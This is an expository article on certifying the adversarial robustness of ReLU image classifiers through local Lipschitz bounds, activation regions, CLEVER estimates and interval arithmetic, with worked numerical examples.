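# Local Lipschitz bounds from activation patterns as robustness certificates for neural networks

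## How does a bound on a network's slope certify a prediction?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer for a particular input stays the same when that input changes a little. Interest in such proofs grew out of image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that trained networks labelled correctly and used an optimizer to search for small pixel changes that would alter the label. They found such changes for every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples, and the changes are known as adversarial perturbations. Random noise rarely produces an adversarial example. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly labelled, while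 adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Testing a network against known attacks does little to establish that it is robust. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that withstood the known attacks until stronger or better-tuned attacks weakened them. A certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no attack has tried.

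### Scores, distances and radii

A classifier takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, such as pixel values, computes a score $f_j(x)$ for each of $K$ classes, and predicts the class $c$ with the highest score. Its margin over a rival class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

The prediction holds as long as every margin stays positive. Many networks end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the scores before the softmax determine the prediction.

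To speak of a small perturbation $\delta$ one needs a measure of size, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The inputs within distance $R$ of $x$ form a ball, $B_p(x,R)$, with $p = 2$ or $p = \infty$. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 lets every pixel change by up to 0.01 at once. An l2 ball of the same radius limits the Euclidean length of the combined change, so one pixel may change by 0.01, or a hundred pixels by 0.001 each.

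The true radius at $x$ is the distance to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion. A successful attack at distance $r$ shows that the true radius is at most $r$. A certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, because a method has proved that the prediction cannot change within that distance. For a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method certifies at a stated radius. Correctness is a separate requirement because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that misclassifies $x$ with high confidence may have a valid certificate that it stays wrong nearby.

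There are several ways to obtain a certified radius. Some methods bound the scores over the whole ball and check that class $c$ always has the highest one. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and applies to the voting classifier, not the original network. The Lipschitz approach bounds how fast the margins can fall as the input changes.

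### Slopes and Lipschitz constants

The networks in question are mostly ReLU networks, which alternate matrices with one very simple nonlinear function:

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(l)} = \max\big(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)},\, 0\big), \qquad f(x) = W^{(H)}h^{(H-1)} + b^{(H)}.$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are the trained weights and biases, and $l$ runs from 1 to $H-1$. The ReLU, $\max(z,0)$, acts on each neuron separately, leaving positive inputs unchanged and setting the rest to zero. The resulting network is continuous and piecewise linear, so a margin has a gradient everywhere except at the kinks where linear pieces meet.

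How steep can such a function $g$ get over a set $S$ of inputs? The Lipschitz constant answers with the worst ratio of output change to input change. For a single output it is

$$L(g,S) = \sup_{y,z \in S,\; y \neq z} \frac{|g(y)-g(z)|}{\|y-z\|_p}.$$

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, call the Lipschitz constant over $S$ global if $S$ is the whole input space and local if $S$ is the ball $B_p(x,R)$. A Lipschitz bound is any number proven to be at least as large as the constant.

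Over a ball, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm that occurs there, measured in the dual norm, whose exponent $q$ satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The dual norm is l2 when perturbations are measured in l2, and l1 (the sum of absolute values) when they are measured in l-infinity. It is the right norm because of Hölder's inequality, $|v\cdot\delta| \le \|v\|_q\|\delta\|_p$. If the gradient is $(3,-4)$, for example, an l2 perturbation of size 0.1 changes the output most when it points along the gradient, by $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. An l-infinity perturbation of size 0.1 can move both coordinates by 0.1, with signs chosen so that their effects add, and change the output by $7 \times 0.1 = 0.7$.

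The kinks of a ReLU network do not invalidate the bound. A straight line between two points of the ball stays inside the ball and crosses finitely many linear pieces. On each piece, the output changes by at most the dual norm of that piece's gradient times the length crossed. These lengths add up to the distance between the two points, so the total change is at most the largest of these dual norms times that distance. Weng and colleagues give the formal version of this argument using one-sided directional derivatives.

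### The certificate lemma

Let $L_j$ be a bound on the slope of the margin $m_j$ over $B_p(x,R)$, for each rival $j$. Then the network predicts $c$ at $x+\delta$ for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_p < \min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j\neq c} \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j}\Big\}.$$

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) state the result in this form in *RecurJac*. For the proof, since $\|\delta\|_p < R$, the point $x+\delta$ lies in the ball where $L_j$ is valid, so $m_j(x+\delta) \ge m_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|_p$. Since $\|\delta\|_p < m_j(x)/L_j$, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, and the predicted class keeps the highest score. Weng and colleagues draw this as a double cone. Two lines with slopes $+L_j$ and $-L_j$ start from the known margin at $x$, and the function must stay between them. The lower line reaches zero at distance $m_j(x)/L_j$.

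The lemma is false without the cap $R$. Consider a classifier with one input, two classes and a single neuron, whose margin is $m(x) = 1 - 10\max(x-1,\,0)$. The margin is 1 up to $x=1$ and then falls to zero at $x=1.1$, so the true radius at $x=0$ is 1.1. Over the ball of radius 0.5 around $x=0$, the slope is zero, which makes the quotient $m/L$ infinite. An infinite radius would be wrong, because $L$ bounds the slope only inside the ball. With the cap, the certified radius is 0.5.

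Enlarging the ball to $R = 1$ keeps the slope at zero and raises the certified radius to 1. With $R = 1.05$, the ball includes some of the steep part, so $L$ jumps to 10 and the certified radius falls to 0.1, the same radius the global constant gives. In general, the slope bound can only grow with the ball, so $R$ rises while the quotient falls, and the best choice is where they cross. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, include the maximization over $R$ in their theorem and solve it by binary search. In support of local constants, they argue that an ideal robust classifier has a similar shape, nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between classes, and that a global constant reflects only the transitions.

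### Why bound the margin and not the scores?

Bounding the slope of the margin $f_c - f_j$ directly can certify a larger radius than bounding the slope of each score separately and adding the two. The sum is a valid bound, since $\|\nabla f_c - \nabla f_j\|_q \le \|\nabla f_c\|_q + \|\nabla f_j\|_q$, but it can be loose because scores often rise and fall together, and a change common to both does not affect the prediction. Suppose $f_1(x) = 10x+1$ and $f_2(x) = 9x$. At $x=0$ the margin is 1. The separate slopes add up to 19 and certify a radius of 1/19, about 0.053. The margin is $x+1$, with slope 1, and certifies a radius of 1, which is the true radius because the two scores tie at $x=-1$. Hein and Andriushchenko show that the margin bound is always exact for linear classifiers.

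Its price is one slope bound per rival, 999 of them for a network with a thousand classes. For l2 perturbations there is a cheaper shortcut. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, take a single bound $L_F$ on the whole vector of scores and certify the radius

$$\frac{\min_{j\neq c} m_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L_F}.$$

A margin is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has $+1$ at position $c$, $-1$ at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The factor $\sqrt 2$ is the length of that second vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the same statement for a general $\ell_p$ norm on both inputs and scores, with the factor $2^{1-1/p}$, which reaches 2 for $\ell_\infty$. If $L_F$ holds only on a ball, the cap $R$ still applies.

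The shortcut loses nothing when the two scores move in exactly opposite directions at the network's fastest rate, but it loses a lot when they move together. In the example above, $L_F = \sqrt{10^2+9^2} \approx 13.5$, and the certified radius is again about 0.053 instead of 1. The shortcut also uses the steepest direction in the whole score vector for every pair of classes, even if that direction belongs to a class whose score is far from the highest. In their experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues use an intermediate method. They bound the network only up to its last matrix and multiply that bound by $\|w_c - w_j\|_2$, the distance between the two classes' rows in that matrix. This recovers part of the cancellation and requires only one bound and some subtractions.

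### From layer norms to the largest gradient in a ball

The lemma takes $L_j$ as given. The oldest way to get one is in the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues observed that a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and that a matrix $W$ stretches Euclidean distances by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|$, its largest singular value. Biases cancel when one subtracts two outputs. Hence

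$$L \le \|W^{(H)}\|\cdot\|W^{(H-1)}\|\cdots\|W^{(1)}\|$$

is a global Lipschitz bound for the entire network. They computed the factors for AlexNet, the image classifier that had won wide attention a year earlier, and got values from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. The eight factors multiply to about 790,000, before any allowance for the normalization layers. By the shortcut above, a margin of 10 would then certify a radius below one hundred-thousandth. The paper is clear about what such a figure means. A large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small one would rule them out. The authors used the product to explain the instability they had found, and suggested penalizing it in training; they did not compute a safe radius for individual images.

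Hein and Andriushchenko did. Their 2017 theorem is the certificate lemma for classifiers with continuous gradients, where $L_j$ is the largest gradient of the margin in the ball, and they worked out a bound on that gradient for networks with one hidden layer. Instead of the ReLU they used softplus, $\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha z})$, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. If hidden neuron $r$ has input weights $u_r$, the squared length of the margin's gradient at a point $y$ is a double sum over neurons,

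$$\|\nabla m_j(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,s} \beta_{rs}\,\sigma'(u_r\cdot y)\,\sigma'(u_s\cdot y),$$

where the numbers $\beta_{rs}$ depend only on the weights. The position $y$ enters through $\sigma'$ alone, a soft switch that climbs from 0 to 1 as a neuron's input grows. Inside an l2 ball of radius $R$, the input of neuron $r$ stays within $R\|u_r\|_2$ of its value at $x$. So one puts the highest possible switch values into the terms with positive $\beta_{rs}$ and the lowest into the negative ones, and the sum bounds the squared slope over the whole ball. The bound is safe but not exact, because a neuron may take its highest value in one term and its lowest in another, which no single $y$ could bring about.

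They then compared certified radii from this local bound with radii from a global one, on networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The local bound gave larger radii for every training method. The global radius averaged 0.69 of the local one on MNIST without regularization, and 0.13 on CIFAR-10 with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. This has held up for networks with ordinary training, but Brau and colleagues review ten years of work on networks whose layers keep the global constant small by design, and these yield usable certificates from a single pass through the network.

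### A sampled slope is not a bound

The formula for one hidden layer does not extend efficiently to deeper networks because, as Hein and Andriushchenko note, one has to treat almost every path through the network separately. Weng and colleagues wanted a figure for large image networks, so they still used the lemma but estimated the slope instead of proving a bound on it. Their score, CLEVER, computes gradients at random points of the ball and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient. The scores agreed well with the distances at which strong attacks succeeded. But a sample usually misses the steepest point, so CLEVER tends to underestimate the slope and therefore overestimate the safe radius.

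In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) built a case in which CLEVER fails completely. He placed a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each input value to one of 255 steps per unit. The network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool, but its gradient is now zero at almost every point, so CLEVER's samples find no slope and it rates the network as highly robust. A staircase has jumps and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant, which would put it outside the method's scope, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep, narrow ramps. This makes the constant finite, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small. CLEVER can therefore miss the steepest slopes, and the paper notes that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

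The staircase shows that a good CLEVER score cannot serve as a certificate, because the user cannot tell a flat function from a badly sampled one. The example is contrived, so it does not show that CLEVER misjudges typical networks. Searching for the steepest point by gradient ascent does not give a certificate either. As Huang and colleagues note, it finds slopes that actually occur, so it approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. Such estimates are still useful for judging how loose a proved bound is. The lemma needs a sound $L_j$, meaning one at least as large as every slope in the ball, including slopes at points nobody has checked.

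## What does an activation pattern say about the slope?

A ReLU network has a single slope on each of its linear pieces, so there are only finitely many slopes to cover in a ball. The slope on each piece is a product of matrices determined by which neurons are on.

### The slope and the edges of a region

Run the network on an input $x$. Each hidden neuron receives a number, its pre-activation, and the neuron is on if this number is positive and off otherwise. The full list of these states is the activation pattern of $x$. For each hidden layer $l$, write the pattern as a diagonal matrix $D^{(l)}$, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For any input $y$ with the same pattern, applying the ReLU is the same as multiplying by $D^{(l)}$, so the maximum disappears from the formula:

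$$f(y) = W^{(H)}D^{(H-1)}\Big(\cdots D^{(1)}\big(W^{(1)}y + b^{(1)}\big)\cdots\Big) + b^{(H)}.$$

This is a linear function plus a constant. The biases contribute only to the constant, and the slope is

$$J = W^{(H)}D^{(H-1)}W^{(H-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}.$$

$J$ has one row per class, and the slope of the margin $m_j$ is row $c$ minus row $j$. Each entry of $J$ is a sum over the paths from one input to one score. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on, and zero otherwise.

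Which inputs share the pattern? Take neuron $i$ in layer $l$. As long as the neurons in the layers below keep their states, its pre-activation is a linear function $v_i^{(l)}\cdot y + a_i^{(l)}$, where $v_i^{(l)}$ is row $i$ of $W^{(l)}D^{(l-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}$. The neuron keeps its own state as long as

$$v_i^{(l)}\cdot y + a_i^{(l)} \ge 0 \ \text{ (on)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_i^{(l)}\cdot y + a_i^{(l)} \le 0 \ \text{ (off)}.$$

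Each hidden neuron gives one such inequality, and together they define a convex polyhedron, the activation region of $x$. An input on the boundary between two regions satisfies the inequalities of both. The two regions' formulas agree there because a neuron with pre-activation zero outputs zero whether it is treated as active or inactive.

*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves this layer by layer and gives an algorithm based on the proof. During a forward pass, the algorithm keeps a matrix and a vector that express the current pre-activations in terms of the input. At each layer it stores the rows as inequalities, reversing the sign for neurons that are off. It then sets those neurons' rows to zero and multiplies by the next weight matrix. One pass yields both the region and the slope, whereas standard automatic differentiation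 would need a separate gradient call for every neuron. Neighbouring regions may have the same slope, so an activation region can be smaller than the linear piece it belongs to.

### An example with three neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons, no biases and one output, which is the margin of the predicted class over its only rival:

$$g(x) = \max(x_1+x_2,\,0) - \max(x_1-x_2,\,0) + 2\max(-x_1-x_2,\,0).$$

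The input is $x_0 = (1, 0.5)$, and l-infinity measures the perturbations. The pre-activations at $x_0$ are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so neurons 1 and 2 are on, neuron 3 is off, and $g(x_0) = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. With $D^{(1)} = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,0)$, the slope formula gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = (1,1) - (1,-1) = (0,2).$$

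Three neurons could form eight patterns. Away from the edges, only four occur, because neurons 1 and 3 receive opposite inputs, so exactly one of them is on.

| Region | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Margin | Slope | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2>0$, $x_1>x_2$ | on, on, off | $2x_2$ | $(0,2)$ | 2 |
| $x_1+x_2>0$, $x_1<x_2$ | on, off, off | $x_1+x_2$ | $(1,1)$ | 2 |
| $x_1+x_2<0$, $x_1>x_2$ | off, on, on | $-3x_1-x_2$ | $(-3,-1)$ | 4 |
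| $x_1+x_2<0$, $x_1<x_2$ | off, off, on | $-2x_1-2x_2$ | $(-2,-2)$ | 4 |

The input lies in the first region. An l-infinity perturbation of size $r$ lowers $x_1+x_2$, which is 1.5 at the input, by at most $2r$, so a perturbation smaller than 0.75 cannot leave the first two regions. In the second region the margin is $x_1+x_2$, which stays positive. In the first it is $2x_2$, which reaches zero when $x_2$ falls by 0.5, to the point $(1,0)$, and is negative just below that point. The true radius is therefore 0.5.

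The certificate lemma gives the same value. For example, both slopes that occur in a ball of radius 0.6 have l1 norm 2, so $L = 2$ is a valid bound there and the certified radius is 0.5. The global constant is 4, attained in the two regions on the far side, and it certifies a radius of only 0.25.

### Certificates from a single region

Knowing only the region that contains $x$ is enough to certify a radius around $x$. Inside the region, the network equals a single linear classifier, whose decision boundary is easy to locate. Nothing is known about the network outside the region, so the certified radius is the smaller of the distance from $x$ to the region's nearest edge and the distance from $x$ to the classifier's decision boundary.

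Both are distances to flat surfaces. To reach the surface $v\cdot y + a = 0$ from $x$, a perturbation must satisfy $v\cdot\delta = -(v\cdot x + a)$. By Hölder's inequality its size is at least $|v\cdot x + a|/\|v\|_q$, and the best direction attains this value. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, apply the formula to every neuron and every rival class, for any $\ell_p$ norm:

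$$d_{\text{edge}}(x) = \min_{l,i}\frac{|v_i^{(l)}\cdot x + a_i^{(l)}|}{\|v_i^{(l)}\|_q}, \qquad d_{\text{dec}}(x) = \min_{j\neq c}\frac{m_j(x)}{\|\nabla m_j(x)\|_q}.$$

The certified radius is $\min\{d_{\text{edge}}, d_{\text{dec}}\}$. This follows from applying the certificate lemma to the largest ball that fits inside the region, where $R = d_{\text{edge}}$ and the slope bound is the slope itself. If $d_{\text{dec}} \le d_{\text{edge}}$, the nearest point of the linear classifier's decision boundary lies in the region. The network's decision boundary also passes through that point, so the certified radius equals the true radius.

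In the example, neuron 2 is closest to switching. Its pre-activation is 0.5 and its weights $(1,-1)$ have l1 norm 2, so it switches at distance 0.25 from $x_0$. Neurons 1 and 3 switch at distance 0.75. The decision boundary is at distance $1/2$, so the certified radius is the smaller value, 0.25, which is half the true radius. The closest misclassified points lie inside the region, directly below $x_0$, but the square of half-width 0.5 around $x_0$ also crosses the region's edge at its upper left, and the one-region certificate does not apply beyond that edge.

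Singla and Feizi call the Euclidean version the Simplex certificate. It has a closed form at any depth and is differentiable, so training could in principle increase it. They tested it on MNIST against two attacks, DeepFool and an iterative gradient method. The size of the perturbation each attack finds is an upper limit on the true radius. One network had a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and classified digits as above or below 5, and the other had hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons and recognized all ten digits. On both networks, the certificates were smaller than the perturbations from either attack, as valid lower bounds must be. For some images on the deeper network, the gap to DeepFool was small, so the certificate was nearly exact.

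On the single-layer network, Singla and Feizi also tested an alternative they devised, the decision boundary certificate. It allows each neuron's state to take any value from 0 to 1, finds the smallest margin that any combination of states produces at $x$, and divides that margin by a product of weight norms. The Simplex certificate was clearly better on every image. The three-neuron example suggests why. Switching all the neurons off makes the formula's margin zero, so the decision boundary certificate is zero, even though no input near $x_0$ has that pattern.

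The Simplex certificate is also very fast to compute. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, Singla and Feizi report 0.04 seconds, against 13 to 21 seconds for three methods that bound the network over an entire ball (Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN-Ada). They copied the other methods' times from the original papers, so differences in hardware and code explain part of the gap, but probably not all of a factor of 300 or more. The comparison covers only speed. Croce and colleagues found that their own one-region bounds on the radius were slightly worse than those of two whole-ball methods.

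The certificate is weak because it is limited by the distance to the nearest surface at which some neuron switches, and a network with thousands of neurons has thousands of these surfaces. Croce and colleagues observe that after ordinary training the regions between them are so small that the guarantee means little. They also counted how often the guaranteed radius equals the true Euclidean radius. For ordinarily trained fully connected networks, it did so for 0.02% of test images on MNIST, at most 0.37% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and at most 1.12% on German traffic signs. For convolutional networks, the share rounded to zero on all three datasets.

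When the condition holds, the exact radius is a good way to test attacks. Croce and colleagues obtained it for 12,596 of 12,630 test images on a traffic-sign network they had trained to have large regions. They compared these radii with the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time. For 2,330 images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than necessary, and in the worst case 235% longer, so judging by the attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness on those images.

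### Why the slope at the input is not enough

The distance $d_{\text{dec}}$, the margin divided by the norm of the slope at the input, is not in general a valid certificate on its own, because the slope can change beyond the edge of the region. In the example it gives 0.5, which is correct even though the ball leaves the region at 0.25. It is correct only because the slope on the other side of the edge, $(1,1)$, happens to have the same l1 norm.

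On the same network, the quotient is no longer a valid certificate if perturbations are measured in $\ell_2$ and the input is $(1, 1.2)$. This point lies in the second region, with margin 2.2 and slope $(1,1)$, whose Euclidean length is $\sqrt2$, so the quotient is $2.2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.56$. But the margin falls to zero at $(1,0)$, which is 1.2 away, because the path there crosses into the first region, where the slope is $(0,2)$, with length 2. Dividing by the larger of the two lengths gives $2.2/2 = 1.1$, which is a valid certificate. Croce and colleagues accordingly treat $d_{\text{dec}}$ as a good proxy for the true distance when a region's edge is closer, and use it in training, but they do not certify with it.

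Certifying a ball that extends beyond one region requires the largest slope norm among all the regions it intersects. Croce and colleagues extend their bound by checking neighbouring regions, but this search grows quickly with the radius.

### Slopes at the edges

At an edge the network has no single slope. For one output, adding up the changes along a straight line showed that the bound still holds despite the edges. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves a general version for any number of outputs, any norms and any Lipschitz function. It replaces the gradient with Clarke's generalized Jacobian, an object from nonsmooth analysis. At a point $y$, this is a set of matrices, $\delta_f(y)$. To define it, consider every sequence of points that converges to $y$, where the function has a Jacobian at each point and these Jacobians converge.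 The set consists of the limits of these Jacobians and all weighted averages of those limits.

For a ReLU network, the set at a point inside a region contains one matrix, the slope of that region. At a point on an edge, it contains the slopes of all the regions that touch there and every weighted average of them. At $(0.75, 0.75)$ in the example, it consists of the vectors $(t, 2-t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, all of which have l1 norm 2.

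The theorem equates the local Lipschitz constant over an open set $S$ with the largest norm in the generalized Jacobian:

$$\sup_{y\neq z \in S}\frac{\|f(y)-f(z)\|_\beta}{\|y-z\|_\alpha} \;=\; \sup_{y\in S,\; G\in\delta_f(y)} \|G\|_{\alpha,\beta}.$$

Here $G$ is a matrix with one row per output, and $\|G\|_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the largest factor by which $G$ can stretch a vector, with length measured in the $\alpha$ norm before multiplication by $G$ and in the $\beta$ norm after. For a single output, this factor is the dual norm of the gradient.

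Jordan and Dimakis first show that the edges can be ignored. A norm is convex, so its largest value over a set of matrices and their mixtures is attained at an unmixed matrix, and only points with an ordinary Jacobian matter. The same argument along the segment from $y$ to $z$ shows that the left side cannot exceed the right. For the reverse inequality, they choose a point whose Jacobian has nearly the largest norm and take a tiny step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most.

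For certificates, $S$ must contain the segment between any two of its points, as a ball does but some open sets do not. Without this condition, a function can equal 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval, so its slope is zero throughout $S$ even though its values differ. $S$ must also be open. The closed l-infinity ball of radius 0.75 around $x_0$ touches the line $x_1+x_2=0$ only at the corner $(0.25,-0.25)$. The generalized Jacobian there includes $(-3,-1)$, which has norm 4, although the ratio of output change to input distance never exceeds 2 for any pair of points in the ball. Excluding the boundary removes this discrepancy.

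### When automatic differentiation returns the wrong slope

In practice, slopes come from backpropagation, the efficient form of the chain rule that deep-learning libraries implement. The chain rule requires smooth functions, and on a ReLU network it can fail. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as

$$I(x) = 2x - \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0).$$

Its slope is 1 everywhere. At $x=0$, both neurons have input 0, where the ReLU has no derivative and a library has to pick a value. PyTorch picks 0 for both, so the two terms drop out and it returns a slope of 2. The largest slope that PyTorch returns over a ball around zero would be 2, twice the correct Lipschitz constant.

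The mistake comes from a pattern that no real region has, since exactly one of the two neurons is on at either side of zero. Jordan and Dimakis rule this out with a condition they call general position. Let the kernel of a neuron be the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is exactly zero. A network with $d$ inputs is in general position if, for every set of $k$ neurons, the points common to their kernels form finitely many pieces of dimension $d-k$. With two inputs, each kernel must consist of line segments, half-lines or lines, two kernels may meet only at isolated points, and three may never meet. The identity network violates the condition because it has one input and two kernels that coincide at zero.

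In general position, a point on $k$ kernels touches $2^k$ regions, one for each way of switching those $k$ neurons on or off. Whatever derivatives a library uses at the kink, it returns the slope of one of these regions or a mixture of their slopes, so the set of possible results is exactly the generalized Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis also show that the weight settings outside general position have measure zero, so a network with randomly drawn weights and biases is in general position with probability 1.

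A network built by hand may not be in general position. In the example network, neurons 1 and 3 have the same kernel, the line $x_1+x_2=0$, but this creates no spurious slopes. If the chain rule assigns derivatives $a$ and $b$ to the two neurons on that line, their joint contribution is $(a-2b)$ times $(1,1)$, and $a-2b$ ranges from −2 to 1, exactly the range between the two real slopes. General position is therefore sufficient but not necessary. When spurious slopes do appear, a bound over a whole ball is still valid because it also includes the real slopes. The spurious ones can only raise the maximum, which may make the certified radius smaller than necessary.

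### Sampling the regions

To compute CLEVER for a given rival class, Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the input, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest value in each batch. By the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a distribution, that distribution is one of three types. Gradient norms in the ball have an upper limit, which suggests the reverse Weibull distribution, a type with a finite right endpoint. CLEVER fits this distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and uses the fitted endpoint as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at 5.

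Weng and colleagues report that, for nearly all images, a standard test of fit did not reject the reverse Weibull curve. This supports the score only partly, because the test measures how well the curve matches the batch maxima, while the score depends on the curve's endpoint, which lies beyond them. A ReLU network's slope also takes only finitely many values in a ball, so as batches grow, the maxima would concentrate at the largest of these values instead of spreading out along a Weibull curve. At practical batch sizes the curve may still be a fair approximation, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

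The example shows how easily sampling can miss a region. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.751 around $x_0$ extends just past the line $x_1+x_2=0$ at one corner, where the slope norm is 4 instead of 2. This corner makes up less than a millionth of the ball's area, and CLEVER's 512,000 samples would all miss it with probability about 0.64. All 500 batch maxima would then be 2, and a curve fitted to them could not reveal the slope norm of 4.

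A CLEVER score is certainly too high if an attack succeeds with a smaller perturbation. Weng and colleagues tested for such errors on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the Carlini–Wagner attack and l2 distances. For two of the three networks, the attack showed that at most 4% of scores were too high. For Inception-v3 the share was 15% to 25%, depending on the class the attack aimed at, but those scores were usually only slightly too high. Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER with exact Lipschitz constants on small networks and found both overestimates and underestimates.

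Goodfellow's staircase layer, which hides a network's slope at almost every sampled point, is an example of gradient masking, where the computed gradients carry no useful information about how the function changes. He adds that masking can happen unintentionally. A computer rounds every number, so any function it computes is either constant or changes in tiny jumps, like the staircase. In a network with sigmoid units (S-shaped activations that level off at both ends), a gradient far out on the curve may round to exactly zero. CLEVER would then report high robustness without any warning.

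Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the score is a tool for network designers, who know every layer. Their method computes gradients by backpropagation rather than from differences between nearby outputs, so rounding the outputs does not flatten the gradients. It also uses the logits instead of the softmax outputs, which avoids the softmax's saturated region. For layers like the staircase, they borrow a technique from the literature on attacks, in which the forward pass runs the layer as it is but the backward pass treats it as the identity, on the grounds that its output is close to its input.

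The test used a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet with two masking layers in front of it, one that cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. The score fell by 19% to 28%, depending on the layer and the target class, whereas it should have risen sharply if masking made it unreliable. The average scores also stayed below the average perturbations that an attack needed on the unmasked network.

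The reply is convincing for a masking layer that the designer knows about and can replace. It does not help with steep, narrow ramps that arise in the trained weights, because nobody knows to replace them and backpropagation at a random point will correctly compute the flat slope next to them. The substitution also gives the gradients of the network without the staircase. A designer may want to know those gradients, but they do not certify the network that is actually running.

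## Which neurons can switch on or off inside the ball?

Checking the activation patterns in a ball one by one is hopeless beyond very small networks, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Fast methods instead take each neuron separately and prove a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on its pre-activation, valid at every point of the ball. These pre-activation bounds sort the neurons into three classes:

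- always on, if $l \ge 0$;
- always off, if $u \le 0$;
- unstable, if $l < 0 < u$.

A neuron is stable if it is always on or always off inside the ball. Its entry in the matrix $D^{(l)}$ is then fixed at 1 or 0, so only unstable neurons can change the activation pattern. If $k$ neurons are unstable, at most $2^k$ patterns are possible.

The limits need not be exact. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation ranges over $[0.1, 2]$ in the ball, but a method proves only that it lies in $[-0.5, 3]$. The method then treats the neuron as unstable, although it never switches. The Lipschitz bound therefore covers activation patterns that no input in the ball produces. Like the spurious slopes from automatic differentiation, these extra patterns can only make the certificate smaller.

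### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to get the limits is to assume the worst for every weight at once. Suppose each output of the previous layer lies within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$. A weight $w_i$ can then shift the pre-activation by at most $|w_i|r_i$, and for a whole layer

$$Wc + b - |W|r \;\le\; z \;\le\; Wc + b + |W|r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. For an l-infinity ball, the first layer has $c = x$ and every $r_i = R$. (For an l2 ball, the first-layer half-width is $R$ times the Euclidean length of the neuron's weights.) Applying the ReLU to both limits gives the range of each output, whose midpoint and half-width serve as $c$ and $r$ for the next layer.

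In the three-neuron example, every hidden neuron has weights of size 1 on both inputs, so at radius 0.4 its pre-activation moves by at most 0.8. Neuron 1 ranges over $[0.7, 2.3]$ and is always on, neuron 2 ranges over $[-0.3, 1.3]$ and is unstable, and neuron 3 ranges over $[-2.3, -0.7]$ and is always off. Two patterns remain, with slopes $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$. Both slopes have l1 norm 2, so the lemma certifies a radius of $\min(0.4,\, 1/2) = 0.4$.

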